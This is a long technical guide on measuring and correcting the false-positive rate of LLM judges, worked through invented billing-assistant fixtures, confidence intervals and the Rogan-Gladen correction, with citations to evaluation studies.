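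Moving an alarming phrase within a question can also reverse a guard model's decision. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety Reconstructed* when they rewrote an XSTest question so that the words "credit card details" came at a different point. A few copies of a fixture, reworded to move the phrase, would reveal this sensitivity.

Difficult items over-represent rare cases by design. A judge that flags 30% of them may produce false positives on only 2% of ordinary replies to customers, so the company should report the two rates separately.

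### Pair safe items with violations

Real violations are the most realistic known-bad items, but a good product may produce very few. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its staff first sampled real conversations, but found too few failures to measure whether the judges caught them. They replaced the samples with two artificial sets, one of 2,482 borderline or acceptable cases and one of 570 severe failures divided among 21 judges. LLMs wrote most of the severe failures, but staff had to write some of the safety cases by hand because commercial models refused to.

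People reviewed every severe case and dropped the borderline ones. For most of the set, several LLM judges also had to agree that the case was a failure, which favours violations that LLM judges can recognise. A set like this is good for detecting when a judge stops catching obvious violations, but it probably overstates the catch rate on subtle ones. The company should add real violations whenever customers or staff find them.

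An artificial violation is most informative when it differs from a safe item in only one way, because a judge then has to notice that difference to get both right. Shah and colleagues extended this idea to test whether judges notice when an answer cites an outdated document. They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards, and the publisher's index of which RFC replaced which.

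One pair in the test is RFC 6312, published in July 2011, and RFC 6342, which replaced it a month later. Both have the same title. Each such replacement gave the researchers three items, and they matched it with a fourth from another pair of documents:

| Item | Answer under review | Right verdict | Lazy judge that it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Cites RFC 6312 as the current document in October 2026 | Flag | One that passes everything |
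| Control | Cites RFC 6342 in October 2026 | Pass | One that flags everything |
| Date control | Cites RFC 6312 on a date before RFC 6342 existed | Pass | One that flags any old document |
| Decoy | Cites an old RFC that a newer one updated without replacing | Pass | One that flags any document with a newer neighbour on the same subject |

In a pilot, the date controls revealed that Qwen 2.5 32B was flagging old documents without comparing the dates. It caught 42 of 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls.

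The four judges in the main test passed nearly all the date controls. When they had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, they caught 31 to 46 of the 48 faults and flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as its newer neighbour, so they may have assumed that a newer, similar document replaced the older one. Some of those flags are defensible, because the newer RFC described a new version of the same protocol and a reader might prefer it.

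#### Scoring the stated reason

Shah and colleagues required each judge to give a reason for every objection from a short list, such as "replaced", "not yet published" or "content error". They counted a fault as caught only if the judge chose "replaced", so that a judge got no credit for an unrelated complaint. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 faults when it saw only the citation, but gave the right reason for only 11.

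The judge's reasons also affect how false positives are counted on correct answers. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but never because it thought the cited document was out of date. Its false-positive rate for recognising outdated documents is therefore zero on those controls. But a product that blocked an answer after any objection would block 19 correct answers, so the company should record both counts.

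#### A record with gaps

The researchers then gave the judges an official-looking record of whether the cited document was still in force. With a correct record, each judge caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, and three of the four flagged no decoys. A lookup in the record would have done as well, so we learn little about the judges from this result.

To find out whether the judges still read the documents, the researchers deleted half of the replacements from the record. For 24 faults, it now gave the outdated document as "in force", although the judge could see both documents. In a further version, the record carried a warning that it omitted some replacements. Each cell below gives the count with the documents alone, then with the incomplete record, then with the incomplete record and the warning:

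| Judge | Faults caught, out of 24 | Decoys wrongly flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 1 → 22 | 6 → 0 → 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 → 9 → 23 | 8 → 0 → 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 → 9 → 17 | 9 → 4 → 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 → 0 → 5 | 6 → 0 → 1 |

All four judges caught far fewer faults with the incomplete record, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. In most misses, the judge raised no objection. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference.

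The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, though the improvement for Claude was too small to be statistically certain. It also brought back false positives on the decoys, even though the record was right about every decoy. The judges seem to have switched from following the record to following the documents, without comparing the two in each case. The differences between judges are provisional because they rest on 48 replacements from a single collection.

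The company could use the out-of-date balance described earlier to test whether its judge relies too heavily on the account database. In that fixture, the record shows $142.10 as unpaid, but the conversation includes a receipt for that morning's payment.

### Freeze the text and its evidence together

The same sentence can be right with one set of evidence and unsupported with another, so each calibration item has to include both the sentence and its evidence. OpenAI's tutorial *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (May 2024) accidentally shows the problem with leaving evidence out. It uses GPT-4o to generate labelled customer-service conversations for testing a judge. In one of the examples GPT-4o was given to imitate, the assistant offers a full refund because the customer ordered the shirt within the last 30 days. The example is labelled accurate, but neither the conversation nor the policy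 gives an order date. A judge that followed the tutorial's own instruction to mark unsubstantiated claims as wrong would flag this reply.

For the billing assistant, a complete fixture contains the conversation, the reply, the raw output of every tool call, the handbook as it stood that day, and the date. The company's own software should build the judge's prompt from this material, as it does in the product. If the software cuts off the end of the account record, the test will show the resulting false positives, which a test with a handwritten prompt would miss.

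A frozen set also shows when the judge has changed. At MagicSchool, a provider's update to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues report that staff spent considerable time confirming that the products had not gotten worse. Running the old and new versions of the judge on the same frozen items would have answered the question quickly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a new check after every such update.

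### Ten fixtures for the billing assistant

The invented fixtures below use the written rule from earlier and the handbook's three passages on late fees and payment plans. Unless the table gives other evidence, they also use this account record, which the assistant retrieved on 1 March 2027:

- Account type: household
- Current balance: 142.10, due 2027-03-14
- Previous bill: 96.40, issued 2027-01-20, paid in full 2027-02-12

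| | Reply | Evidence that decides it | Right verdict | Fault in the judge that a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Your balance is $142.10, due 14 March." | Current balance in the record | Pass | It doesn't receive or use tool output |
| 2 | "Your balance is $142.10, due 14 March." | The lookup failed and returned no record | Flag | It accepts a plausible figure without support |
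| 3 | "Your balance is $96.40, due 14 March." | $96.40 was the previous bill | Flag | It checks only that the number appears somewhere in the record |
| 4 | "On 1 February, you owed $96.40." | Dates of the previous bill | Pass | It treats any old figure as outdated |
| 5 | "Two late payments within a year would cost $40 in fees." | Handbook: $15 for the first, $25 for the second | Pass | It needs a passage that states the total |
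| 6 | "Two late payments within a year would cost $30 in fees." | The same passages | Flag | It overlooks the higher second fee |
| 7 | "You owe about $142." | Current balance in the record | Pass | It rejects acceptable rounding |
| 8 | "If you pay $142 today, you'll owe nothing." | Ten cents would remain | Flag | It accepts any rounded figure |
| 9 | "Your first late payment would cost $15." | Handbook, plus a newer notice that sets a $20 fee for business accounts only | Pass | It assumes that a newer notice replaces every older rule |
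| 10 | "You can ignore last month's reminder. Your payment arrived on 12 February." | Payment date in the record | Pass | It reacts to the word "ignore" |

Fixtures 1 and 2 have the same text and opposite verdicts. The flag on fixture 2 is correct even if the customer owes $142.10, because the assistant had no basis for the figure.

Fixture 8 is the easiest near-miss to mislabel. The amount is only ten cents off, but a customer who relied on it would leave part of the bill unpaid and might have to pay a late fee. The wording in fixture 7, "about $142", doesn't present the amount as exact.

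Fixtures 9 and 10 still need matching violations. For fixture 9, the assistant could quote the $15 fee to a business customer. For fixture 10, it could tell a customer to ignore a reminder about a bill that is still unpaid. Each known-bad fixture should also include the expected reason, so that flagging fixture 3 for its tone doesn't count as catching the incorrect balance.

### Keep some items unseen

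When the company adjusts the judge's prompt or threshold, it will tend to choose changes that suit the items in front of it, so it should set aside part of the calibration set for the final test only. Valjakka and colleagues faced this problem when choosing thresholds for simple measures of text similarity. They got an optimistic upper limit by choosing the threshold that worked best on all the answers. For their main estimate, they divided the answers into three parts, chose the threshold on two and tested it on the third, rotating until every part had served as the test.

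MagicSchool held no cases in reserve. Its staff compared versions of their judges on the same 2,482 cases used to calculate the published flag rates, and Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may not hold for new cases.

Related fixtures belong in the same part. If fixture 5 were available during development and fixture 6 were in reserve, a worked example about late fees in the judge's prompt could reveal the answer to fixture 6. Once the company changes the judge in response to a result on the reserved items, those items are no longer unseen, and the next final test needs new ones.

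### Check every apparent false positive

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, describe flags that only looked like false positives. They started with 300 questions, each with source passages and a human-written answer. An LLM changed one fact throughout each set of passages. In one set, it changed the growth in attendance at women's professional basketball games from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged all the answers against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

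The automatic labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted falsehood. If it hadn't, a flag counted as a false positive. For the 275 questions whose alterations passed every quality check, the judges gave 1,087 verdicts on answers that hadn't adopted the falsehood. Of those verdicts, 209 were flags, an apparent false-positive rate of 19%.

A person then reviewed 25 of the apparent false positives:

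| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer contained another real error | 22 |
| The answer had adopted the planted falsehood, and the label was wrong | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Genuine false alarm | 0 |

One of the 22 answers was about how recent changes at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had affected lease reporting. It avoided the planted falsehood but credited the SEC's changes with the effects of an accounting standard that, according to the passages, came from a different body. Grok was right to flag the answer, but the automatic label could not record that error.

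The finding is limited because one person made the decisions, the sample was chosen to cover different kinds of answer, and 25 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm share as high as 12%. Fifteen of the 25 were refusals or reports that the passages conflicted. An answer that reported a conflict might be right about the altered passages but wrong about the originals, which the generator never saw. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that a less strict reviewer might call some of these flags artifacts of the experiment, but not false alarms.

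MagicSchool's review had the opposite result. Its original judges had raised 4,002 flags on the artificial cases, and staff found that 99.4% were false. They decided many of these by fixed rules, such as overruling a flag whose explanation contradicted it, so the percentage is less certain than if they had read them all. The two reviews show that flags that look like false positives may be almost all wrong or almost all correct, and that the number of flags doesn't reveal which.

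The billing company should therefore have a person check each apparent false positive against the written rule before counting it:

| The reviewer finds that... | The company should... |
|---|---|
| the flag has no basis under the rule | count a false positive |
| the reply contains a different violation | relabel the fixture as known-bad, or correct the reply and test it again |
| the original label was wrong | correct the label and recalculate the results of every judge tested on it |
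| the rule doesn't settle the case | clarify the rule, or move the fixture to a separate set of ambiguous items |

The reviewer should also check a random sample of the safe items that the judge passed. If the reviewer checked only the flagged items, every correction would lower the false-positive rate, while violations the judge had missed would stay in the set labeled as safe. Selvam and Ghosh included 31 unflagged answers in their review and found no missed errors.

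## Measuring the false-positive rate and its uncertainty

Suppose the billing company takes a random sample of 60 messages that its staff have confirmed as correct and runs the judge once on each. The judge passes 55, flags three, and gives two unreadable replies that contain neither of the expected words. If the company counts the unreadable replies as passes, the false-positive rate is 3 out of 60, or 5%. The company should decide deliberately how to count them and record its decision.

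### Unreadable replies

| How the company counts an unreadable reply | Calculation | False-positive rate | When the rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a pass | 3 / 60 | 5.0% | The product sends the message anyway |
| As a flag | 5 / 60 | 8.3% | The product holds back anything without a clear pass |
| Not at all | 3 / 58 | 5.2% | The product asks again, and the second verdict is usually typical of the rest |

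Unreadable replies can be common. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for free-text verdicts and could not parse about 24% of them, so he made later judges answer in a fixed format. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, could not read about 6% of 52,500 verdicts, and how they counted these changed the sum of a judge's two error rates by up to six percentage points. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates malformed replies from refusals, in which the judge gives no judgement.

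A reply the software misreads is worse than one it can't read. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge graded a small model's answers to trivia questions, and the first results showed 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had already read wrong answers in the transcripts. Their software had searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The same bug in the billing company's software could produce a false-positive rate of 0%, but the known-bad fixtures would expose it because the catch rate would also be 0%.

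### Repeated runs of the same item

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the randomness setting at zero. Verdicts still changed between runs, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge. Repeating a test is therefore a good way to find unstable verdicts, but it adds much less evidence than the same number of verdicts on different inputs would.

Zhang and Martinez measured how much it adds. Seven models each judged 250 answers ten times, under three different prompts. On the 150 easier answers, ten verdicts on one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. The formula is

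effective number of verdicts = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. With ρ at 0.8, ten runs are worth 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 verdicts, and even a thousand runs would be worth no more than 1.25.

If the billing company ran its 60 safe items ten times each, the 600 verdicts would give only about as much information as single verdicts on 73 different items. The simplest sound method is to calculate the share of runs in which the judge flagged each item, average those shares, and compute the uncertainty as if there were 60 verdicts. Reworded copies of one fixture need similar treatment, since a judge that flags one copy will probably flag the others.

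### What 60 items can show

A judge with a true false-positive rate of 2% or 12% could easily flag three of 60 safe items. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small sets:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the company repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

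| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 flags on 60 safe items | 5% | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| 10 flags on 200 safe items | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 50 flags on 1,000 safe items | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 18 flags on 90 safe items (the first billing example) | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 8 catches among 10 violations (the same example) | 80% | 49% to 94% |

The catch rate in the last row is far less certain than the false-positive rate above it, because the 100 sampled messages contained only ten violations.

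The more familiar textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.5% to 10.5% for three flags on 60 items. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. With no flags, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the judge never flags anything wrongly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller sets. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and the two give nearly the same range for this example.

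### When the judge flags nothing

A judge with a true false-positive rate of p passes n independent safe items in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%, which is roughly 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No flags on 100 safe items therefore leaves a rate of up to about 3% possible. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided Wilson interval is a little more cautious and reaches 3.7%.)

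To show that the rate is below a given limit, the company needs at least this many safe items without a single flag:

| Limit | Safe items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on a benchmark of 313 prompts.

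These are minimum numbers, and a good judge will often fail such a test. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 299 safe items. With one flag, the company would need about 470 items in total to show that the rate is under 1%. The company should decide how many items to use before it starts, because adding items until the result looks good makes the calculation invalid.

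### From single claims to whole answers

Many judges check an answer claim by claim, and the product blocks the answer if any claim gets a flag. Even a low false-positive rate per claim can then affect many answers. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and its errors are independent, the chance that a correct answer with k claims gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.98ᵏ:

| Claims in the answer | Correct answers flagged |
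|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial tasks, shows a similar pattern in real answers. It counts a claim as unconfirmed if its checkers found it false or could not verify it. The researchers sorted the model Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. These are not false-positive rates, because the benchmark doesn't report how many unconfirmed claims were right, but false positives would add up across claims in the same way.

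Errors are rarely independent. A judge that can't read one table may flag every claim based on it. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of the claims in one answer out of ten, and none in the other nine. It still flags 2% of correct claims on average, but the false flags are concentrated in fewer answers. It therefore flags only about 10% of correct answers with 20 claims, instead of the 33% expected if errors were independent. *AgenticFinBench* found similar clustering. In every setup it tested, the worst-affected tenth of questions held between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims.

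If a correct answer contains 20 claims and the judge wrongly flags each claim 2% of the time, the share of correct answers flagged could be anywhere from 2%, if the errors always occur together, to 40%, if no two ever occur in the same answer. The company can't work out the right figure from the rate per claim, so it should count flagged answers directly, using correct answers of the length that customers receive.

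### From the flag rate to the rate of real violations

Once the billing judge is running, the company sees how many messages it flags, but not how many contain a violation. The equation used earlier to correct for lenient judges links the two. With r as the share of messages flagged, v the share with a real violation, s the judge's catch rate and f its false-positive rate, it becomes

r = s × v + f × (1 − v)

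Solving for v gives

v = (r − f) / (s − f)

or, in words, true rate = (observed flag rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate). This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of messages, and that calibration gave a false-positive rate of 8% and a catch rate of 90%. Then v is (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or 4.9%. Out of 10,000 messages:

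| | Real violation | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 439 | 761 | 1,200 |
| Judge passes | 49 | 8,751 | 8,800 |
| Total | 488 | 9,512 | 10,000 |

Only 439 of the 1,200 flags are correct, a precision of 37%. If the company had taken the 12% as its assistant's error rate, it would have overestimated the true rate by more than a factor of two.

The correction can also raise the estimate. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, an LLM classified 56.4% of about 4,000 records of poor job recommendations as fixable with information the company already had. The corrected estimate was 66.6%, because the LLM missed more fixable records than it wrongly included.

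#### Precision when violations are rare

The same arithmetic gives the precision at other base rates. The table assumes a catch rate of 90%:

| Messages with a violation | Precision at an 8% false-positive rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 91% |
| 4.9% | 37% | 82% |
| 1% | 10% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

If the company improved its assistant until only one message in 1,000 contained an error, about 99 of every 100 flags from the current judge would be wrong.

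Test sets often hide this because they contain far more violations than real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict unethical behaviour, therefore recalculates precision as if only 8% of cases were unethical. The 8% comes from estimates of how many user requests are malicious, which the researchers treat as the nearest available substitute for the real rate of unethical behaviour. At that base rate, no model they tested had both acceptable precision and an acceptable miss rate.

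### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 4.9% depends on three measured rates, and each has its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes all three. With a flag as positive, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − v)² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + v² × s(1 − s)/m₂ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of messages in the traffic sample, m₁ the number of safe fixtures and m₂ the number of known-bad ones. The square root of the variance is the standard error. For their final interval, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary flags and passes to each count, which works better with small sets and avoids treating a perfect score as certain.

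Suppose the 8% false-positive rate came from 100 safe fixtures, the 90% detection rate from 50 known-bad ones, and the 12% flag rate from 10,000 messages. The 95% interval for the true violation rate is 0% to about 10%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 safe fixtures, so judging another million messages would barely change it. With 1,000 safe fixtures and the same 8%, the interval would narrow to between 2.7% and 7.1%.

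When violations are rare, most labels should therefore go to safe items. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb for dividing a fixed number of labels would assign about 87 of every 100 to safe items and 13 to violations. That division is only for estimating the violation rate, and 13 violations would be too few to measure the catch rate well.

The correction removes a known bias, but the result can still be too imprecise to act on. Lee and colleagues checked their method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Indeed's corrected estimate of 66.6% had a wide interval, from 47.9% to 85.3%, because people had labelled only about 100 records.

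If the company mainly wants to know what share of its flags are correct, staff can check a random sample of them, without knowing the catch rate. Finding 37 correct flags in 100 would put the precision between 28% and 47%.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-positive rate, a difference known as Youden's J. For the billing judge, J is 0.82, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points. For a judge with a J of 0.1, the same error would change it by ten points. Such a judge flags good and bad text at almost the same rate, so its flags contain little information for any formula to use.

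In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, the judge flagged nothing in one dataset, so no correction could show how many faults it had missed. The study also warns against mixing units. Its catch rate was per type of fault, but the correction needed a rate per conversation turn.

The correction can also produce an impossible negative violation rate, as it does when the judge flags 6% of real messages but flagged 8% of the safe fixtures. Small calibration sets make this likely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of film recommendations had only three human labels in one of the two classes, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for reporting, but the company should first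 check whether its safe fixtures are harder to judge than real messages.

#### Traffic unlike the calibration set

Lee and colleagues' method works even when the calibration set contains a larger share of violations than real traffic does. However, it works only if the judge flags safe fixtures at the same rate as safe messages in traffic, and catches known-bad fixtures at the same rate as real violations.

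Difficult safe items don't meet this requirement. The previous section imagined a judge that flags 30% of difficult safe items but only 2% of ordinary ones. If the judge flags 12% of traffic and catches 90% of violations, correcting with the 2% rate gives an estimated violation rate of 11.4%, while correcting with the 30% rate gives an impossible −30%. Only the random sample of ordinary messages is suitable for the correction. Similarly, if artificial violations are easier to catch than real ones, using them makes the corrected rate too low.

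A judge's error rates can also differ between generators. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Measured against those known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
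|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both generators | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a worse estimate than no correction, and its interval missed the true value by a wide margin. Separate error rates gave a valid interval, but it was too wide to be useful. So if the billing company replaces its generator, it needs to measure the judge again on the new generator's messages, even though the judge hasn't changed. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator, with an interval, before trusting any corrected comparison.

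#### Labels from real traffic

The correction in the last row of the table starts from a random sample of the traffic itself. Suppose staff read 200 random messages and find violations in 5%, while the judge flagged 13% of the same 200, overstating the rate by eight points. Subtracting eight points from the 12% it flagged in all traffic gives an estimate of 4%. Fiedler used a refined version that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

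Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled sample is random. Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased when the share of violations in the labelled set differs from the share in the traffic. Prediction-powered inference is therefore usually better when the labels come from a random sample of traffic. When staff collected or wrote the fixtures separately for each class, as in much of the billing company's set, only Rogan-Gladen is suitable, and only if those fixtures are typical of their class.

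### One average can hide many broken judges

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of judge in *VerifierBench*. They asked AI agents to write a program, called a verifier, for each of 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. Each verifier had to accept every valid solution to its task and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the agents had not seen.

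Depending on the model, verifiers from the 19 models rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. A verifier that crashed or gave no readable verdict counted as a failure in both figures, so not every valid solution they failed to accept was a false positive. For every model, though, more than half of these solutions were explicitly rejected.

For nine of the models, Yin and colleagues looked at where the false rejections came from. Between 87.9% and 96.0% came from verifiers that rejected every solution they were tested on, valid or not. A separate set of verifiers by GPT-6 Astra shows what this does to an average. Together they rejected 587 of the 1,566 valid solutions, a false-positive rate of 37%. Few of the individual verifiers were anywhere near that rate:

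| Valid solutions that the verifier accepted | Number of verifiers |
|---|---|
| All | 123 |
| Some | 23 |
| None | 76 |

A single mistaken condition can make a verifier reject every solution. One verifier for a banking task listed the tools an agent was allowed to use but left out a permitted lookup of past disputes. It rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. Those nine rejections are evidence of only one fault, just as ten runs of the same fixture are. Tests on invalid solutions alone would never reveal this fault.

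The rates also depended on the type of task. Averaged over the 19 models, verifiers accepted 79% of valid solutions when the task was to call the right tools, 40% when it was to change code and 28% when it was to bring a system, such as a shop's order database, into the right state.

A judge with a single prompt can likewise work well on one kind of text and badly on another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep memories of earlier tasks, compared an LLM judge's verdicts with reference labels on three datasets. The false-positive rates below follow approximately from the published counts and precision:

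| Dataset | Items | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 417 | 52 | 17% |
| Registrar | 252 | 58 | 29% |
| Enron | 186 | 2 | 1% |

The pooled false-positive rate is about 17%, which would badly mislead anyone using this judge on material like the Enron or registrar data. Most of the false positives, 95 in all, were about confidentiality, where the judge sometimes reported leaks that hadn't happened.

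The billing company should therefore calculate a separate rate for each type of message and combine the rates in the proportions found in its traffic. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct balances and 40% of correct fee totals. If nine messages in ten are about balances and the rest are about fees, the overall rate is 4.9%. The unweighted rate from a calibration set with equal numbers of each would be 20.5%. Neither overall rate shows that customers who ask about fees would lose two in five correct answers.

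Each type needs enough items of its own. Sixty safe items divided among six types leave ten for each, and a judge that flags none of those ten could still have a false-positive rate of 26% on that type.

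## Telling a faulty judge from a faulty generator

Suppose the billing company's judge flags 400 of the assistant's 4,000 replies in one week. The assistant may be making many mistakes, or the judge may be flagging many correct replies. To calibrate the judge and test changes to it, the company keeps a set of replies fixed and varies the judge's prompt, evidence, threshold or model. It keeps the judge fixed while improving the assistant.

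If the company changes both at once, it can't interpret the new flag rate, which depends on the assistant's error rate and on both of the judge's error rates. Suppose the flags fall to 200 after such a double change. Any of the last three rows in this invented table would explain it:

| | Replies with a violation | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Flags | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
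| Before the changes | 2.5% | 90% | 8% | 400 | 10 |
| The judge improved | 2.5% | 90% | 2.8% | 200 | 10 |
| The judge became too lenient | 2.5% | 40% | 4.1% | 200 | 60 |
| The judge became too lenient and the assistant got worse | 6% | 40% | 2.8% | 200 | 144 |

A company that has already changed both its judge and its generator can separate the effects by running the old and new judges on both the old and new replies. Both sets of replies should answer the same customer questions, because a week with fewer questions about fees might also have fewer flags.

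### A score that rose for two reasons

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after grading fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that the new scaffold alone raised the score to 78% and the grading fixes then raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from a better agent and one third from a better grader.

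The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those results. On some tasks whose results never varied, the grader rejected answers for tiny numerical differences. In Anthropic's example, the expected answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. The maintainers marked eight of Opus 4.5's rejected answers as correct and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

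Such errors were harder to notice when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. Opus 4.5 often found valid methods that the maintainers hadn't expected. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a manually checked score only for the top entry, so the 95% isn't directly comparable with the other agents' automatic scores.

### Sorting 40 flags

Anthropic advises developers to read the transcripts of failed tasks to see whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. The billing company can do the same with its flags:

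1. Draw 40 of the week's 400 flags at random. A sample of flags that customers complained about would probably contain too many false positives.
2. Have a person decide whether each reply was right, using the conversation, the raw tool output and the current handbook. The reviewer should do this before reading the judge's explanation, which could influence the decision.
3. Look at exactly what the judge received, and sort each flag by its cause.
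4. Work on the largest group first.

In this invented case, 31 of the 40 flags are false:

| Cause | Flags | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 22 | The judge called a correct balance fabricated | The judge's prompt, evidence, threshold or model |
| Generator error | 9 | The assistant promised that a late payment would incur no fee | The assistant |
| Faulty reference | 6 | The judge's copy of the handbook listed last year's late fee | The handbook copy |
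| Unclear rule | 3 | The assistant wrote "due in two weeks" instead of giving the date | The written rule |

The company decides that the replies in the three unclear cases were acceptable and clarifies the rule. Those three flags count as false, along with the 22 judge errors and the six flags caused by the old handbook.

The Wilson interval from the previous section puts the share of false flags between 62% and 88%. That is precise enough to show that the judge needs fixing first, but not to rank the three smaller groups reliably. Fixing the judge would also make the assistant's mistakes easier to find, because without the 22 judge errors, nine of the remaining 18 flags would reflect real assistant faults. In the meantime, staff should correct any reply that has misled a customer.

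A sample of flags doesn't show what the judge missed, so the company still needs its known-bad fixtures to measure the catch rate.

### What a drop in flags would prove

Now suppose the company skips this review, assumes the assistant is at fault and rewrites the assistant's prompt. It then reruns the same customer questions with the same judge, and the flags fall from 400 to 150. The drop shows that the new prompt changed the replies in a way that affects the judge, but it doesn't show that the replies contain fewer errors.

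Fewer errors can explain at most 80 of the 250 missing flags. If the rewrite had removed every violation and changed nothing else, the judge would still have flagged 8% of 4,000 correct replies, or 320. The other 170 or more missing flags must come from a change in how the assistant writes correct replies. That change could be harmless, such as adding "according to your account record" before each balance, or the assistant might have stopped giving balances and told customers to look them up instead.

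To find out whether the judge or the generator is at fault, staff should review random samples of old and new replies, including ones the judge passed, without knowing which version produced each one. They should count the real errors and the replies that answer the customer's question.

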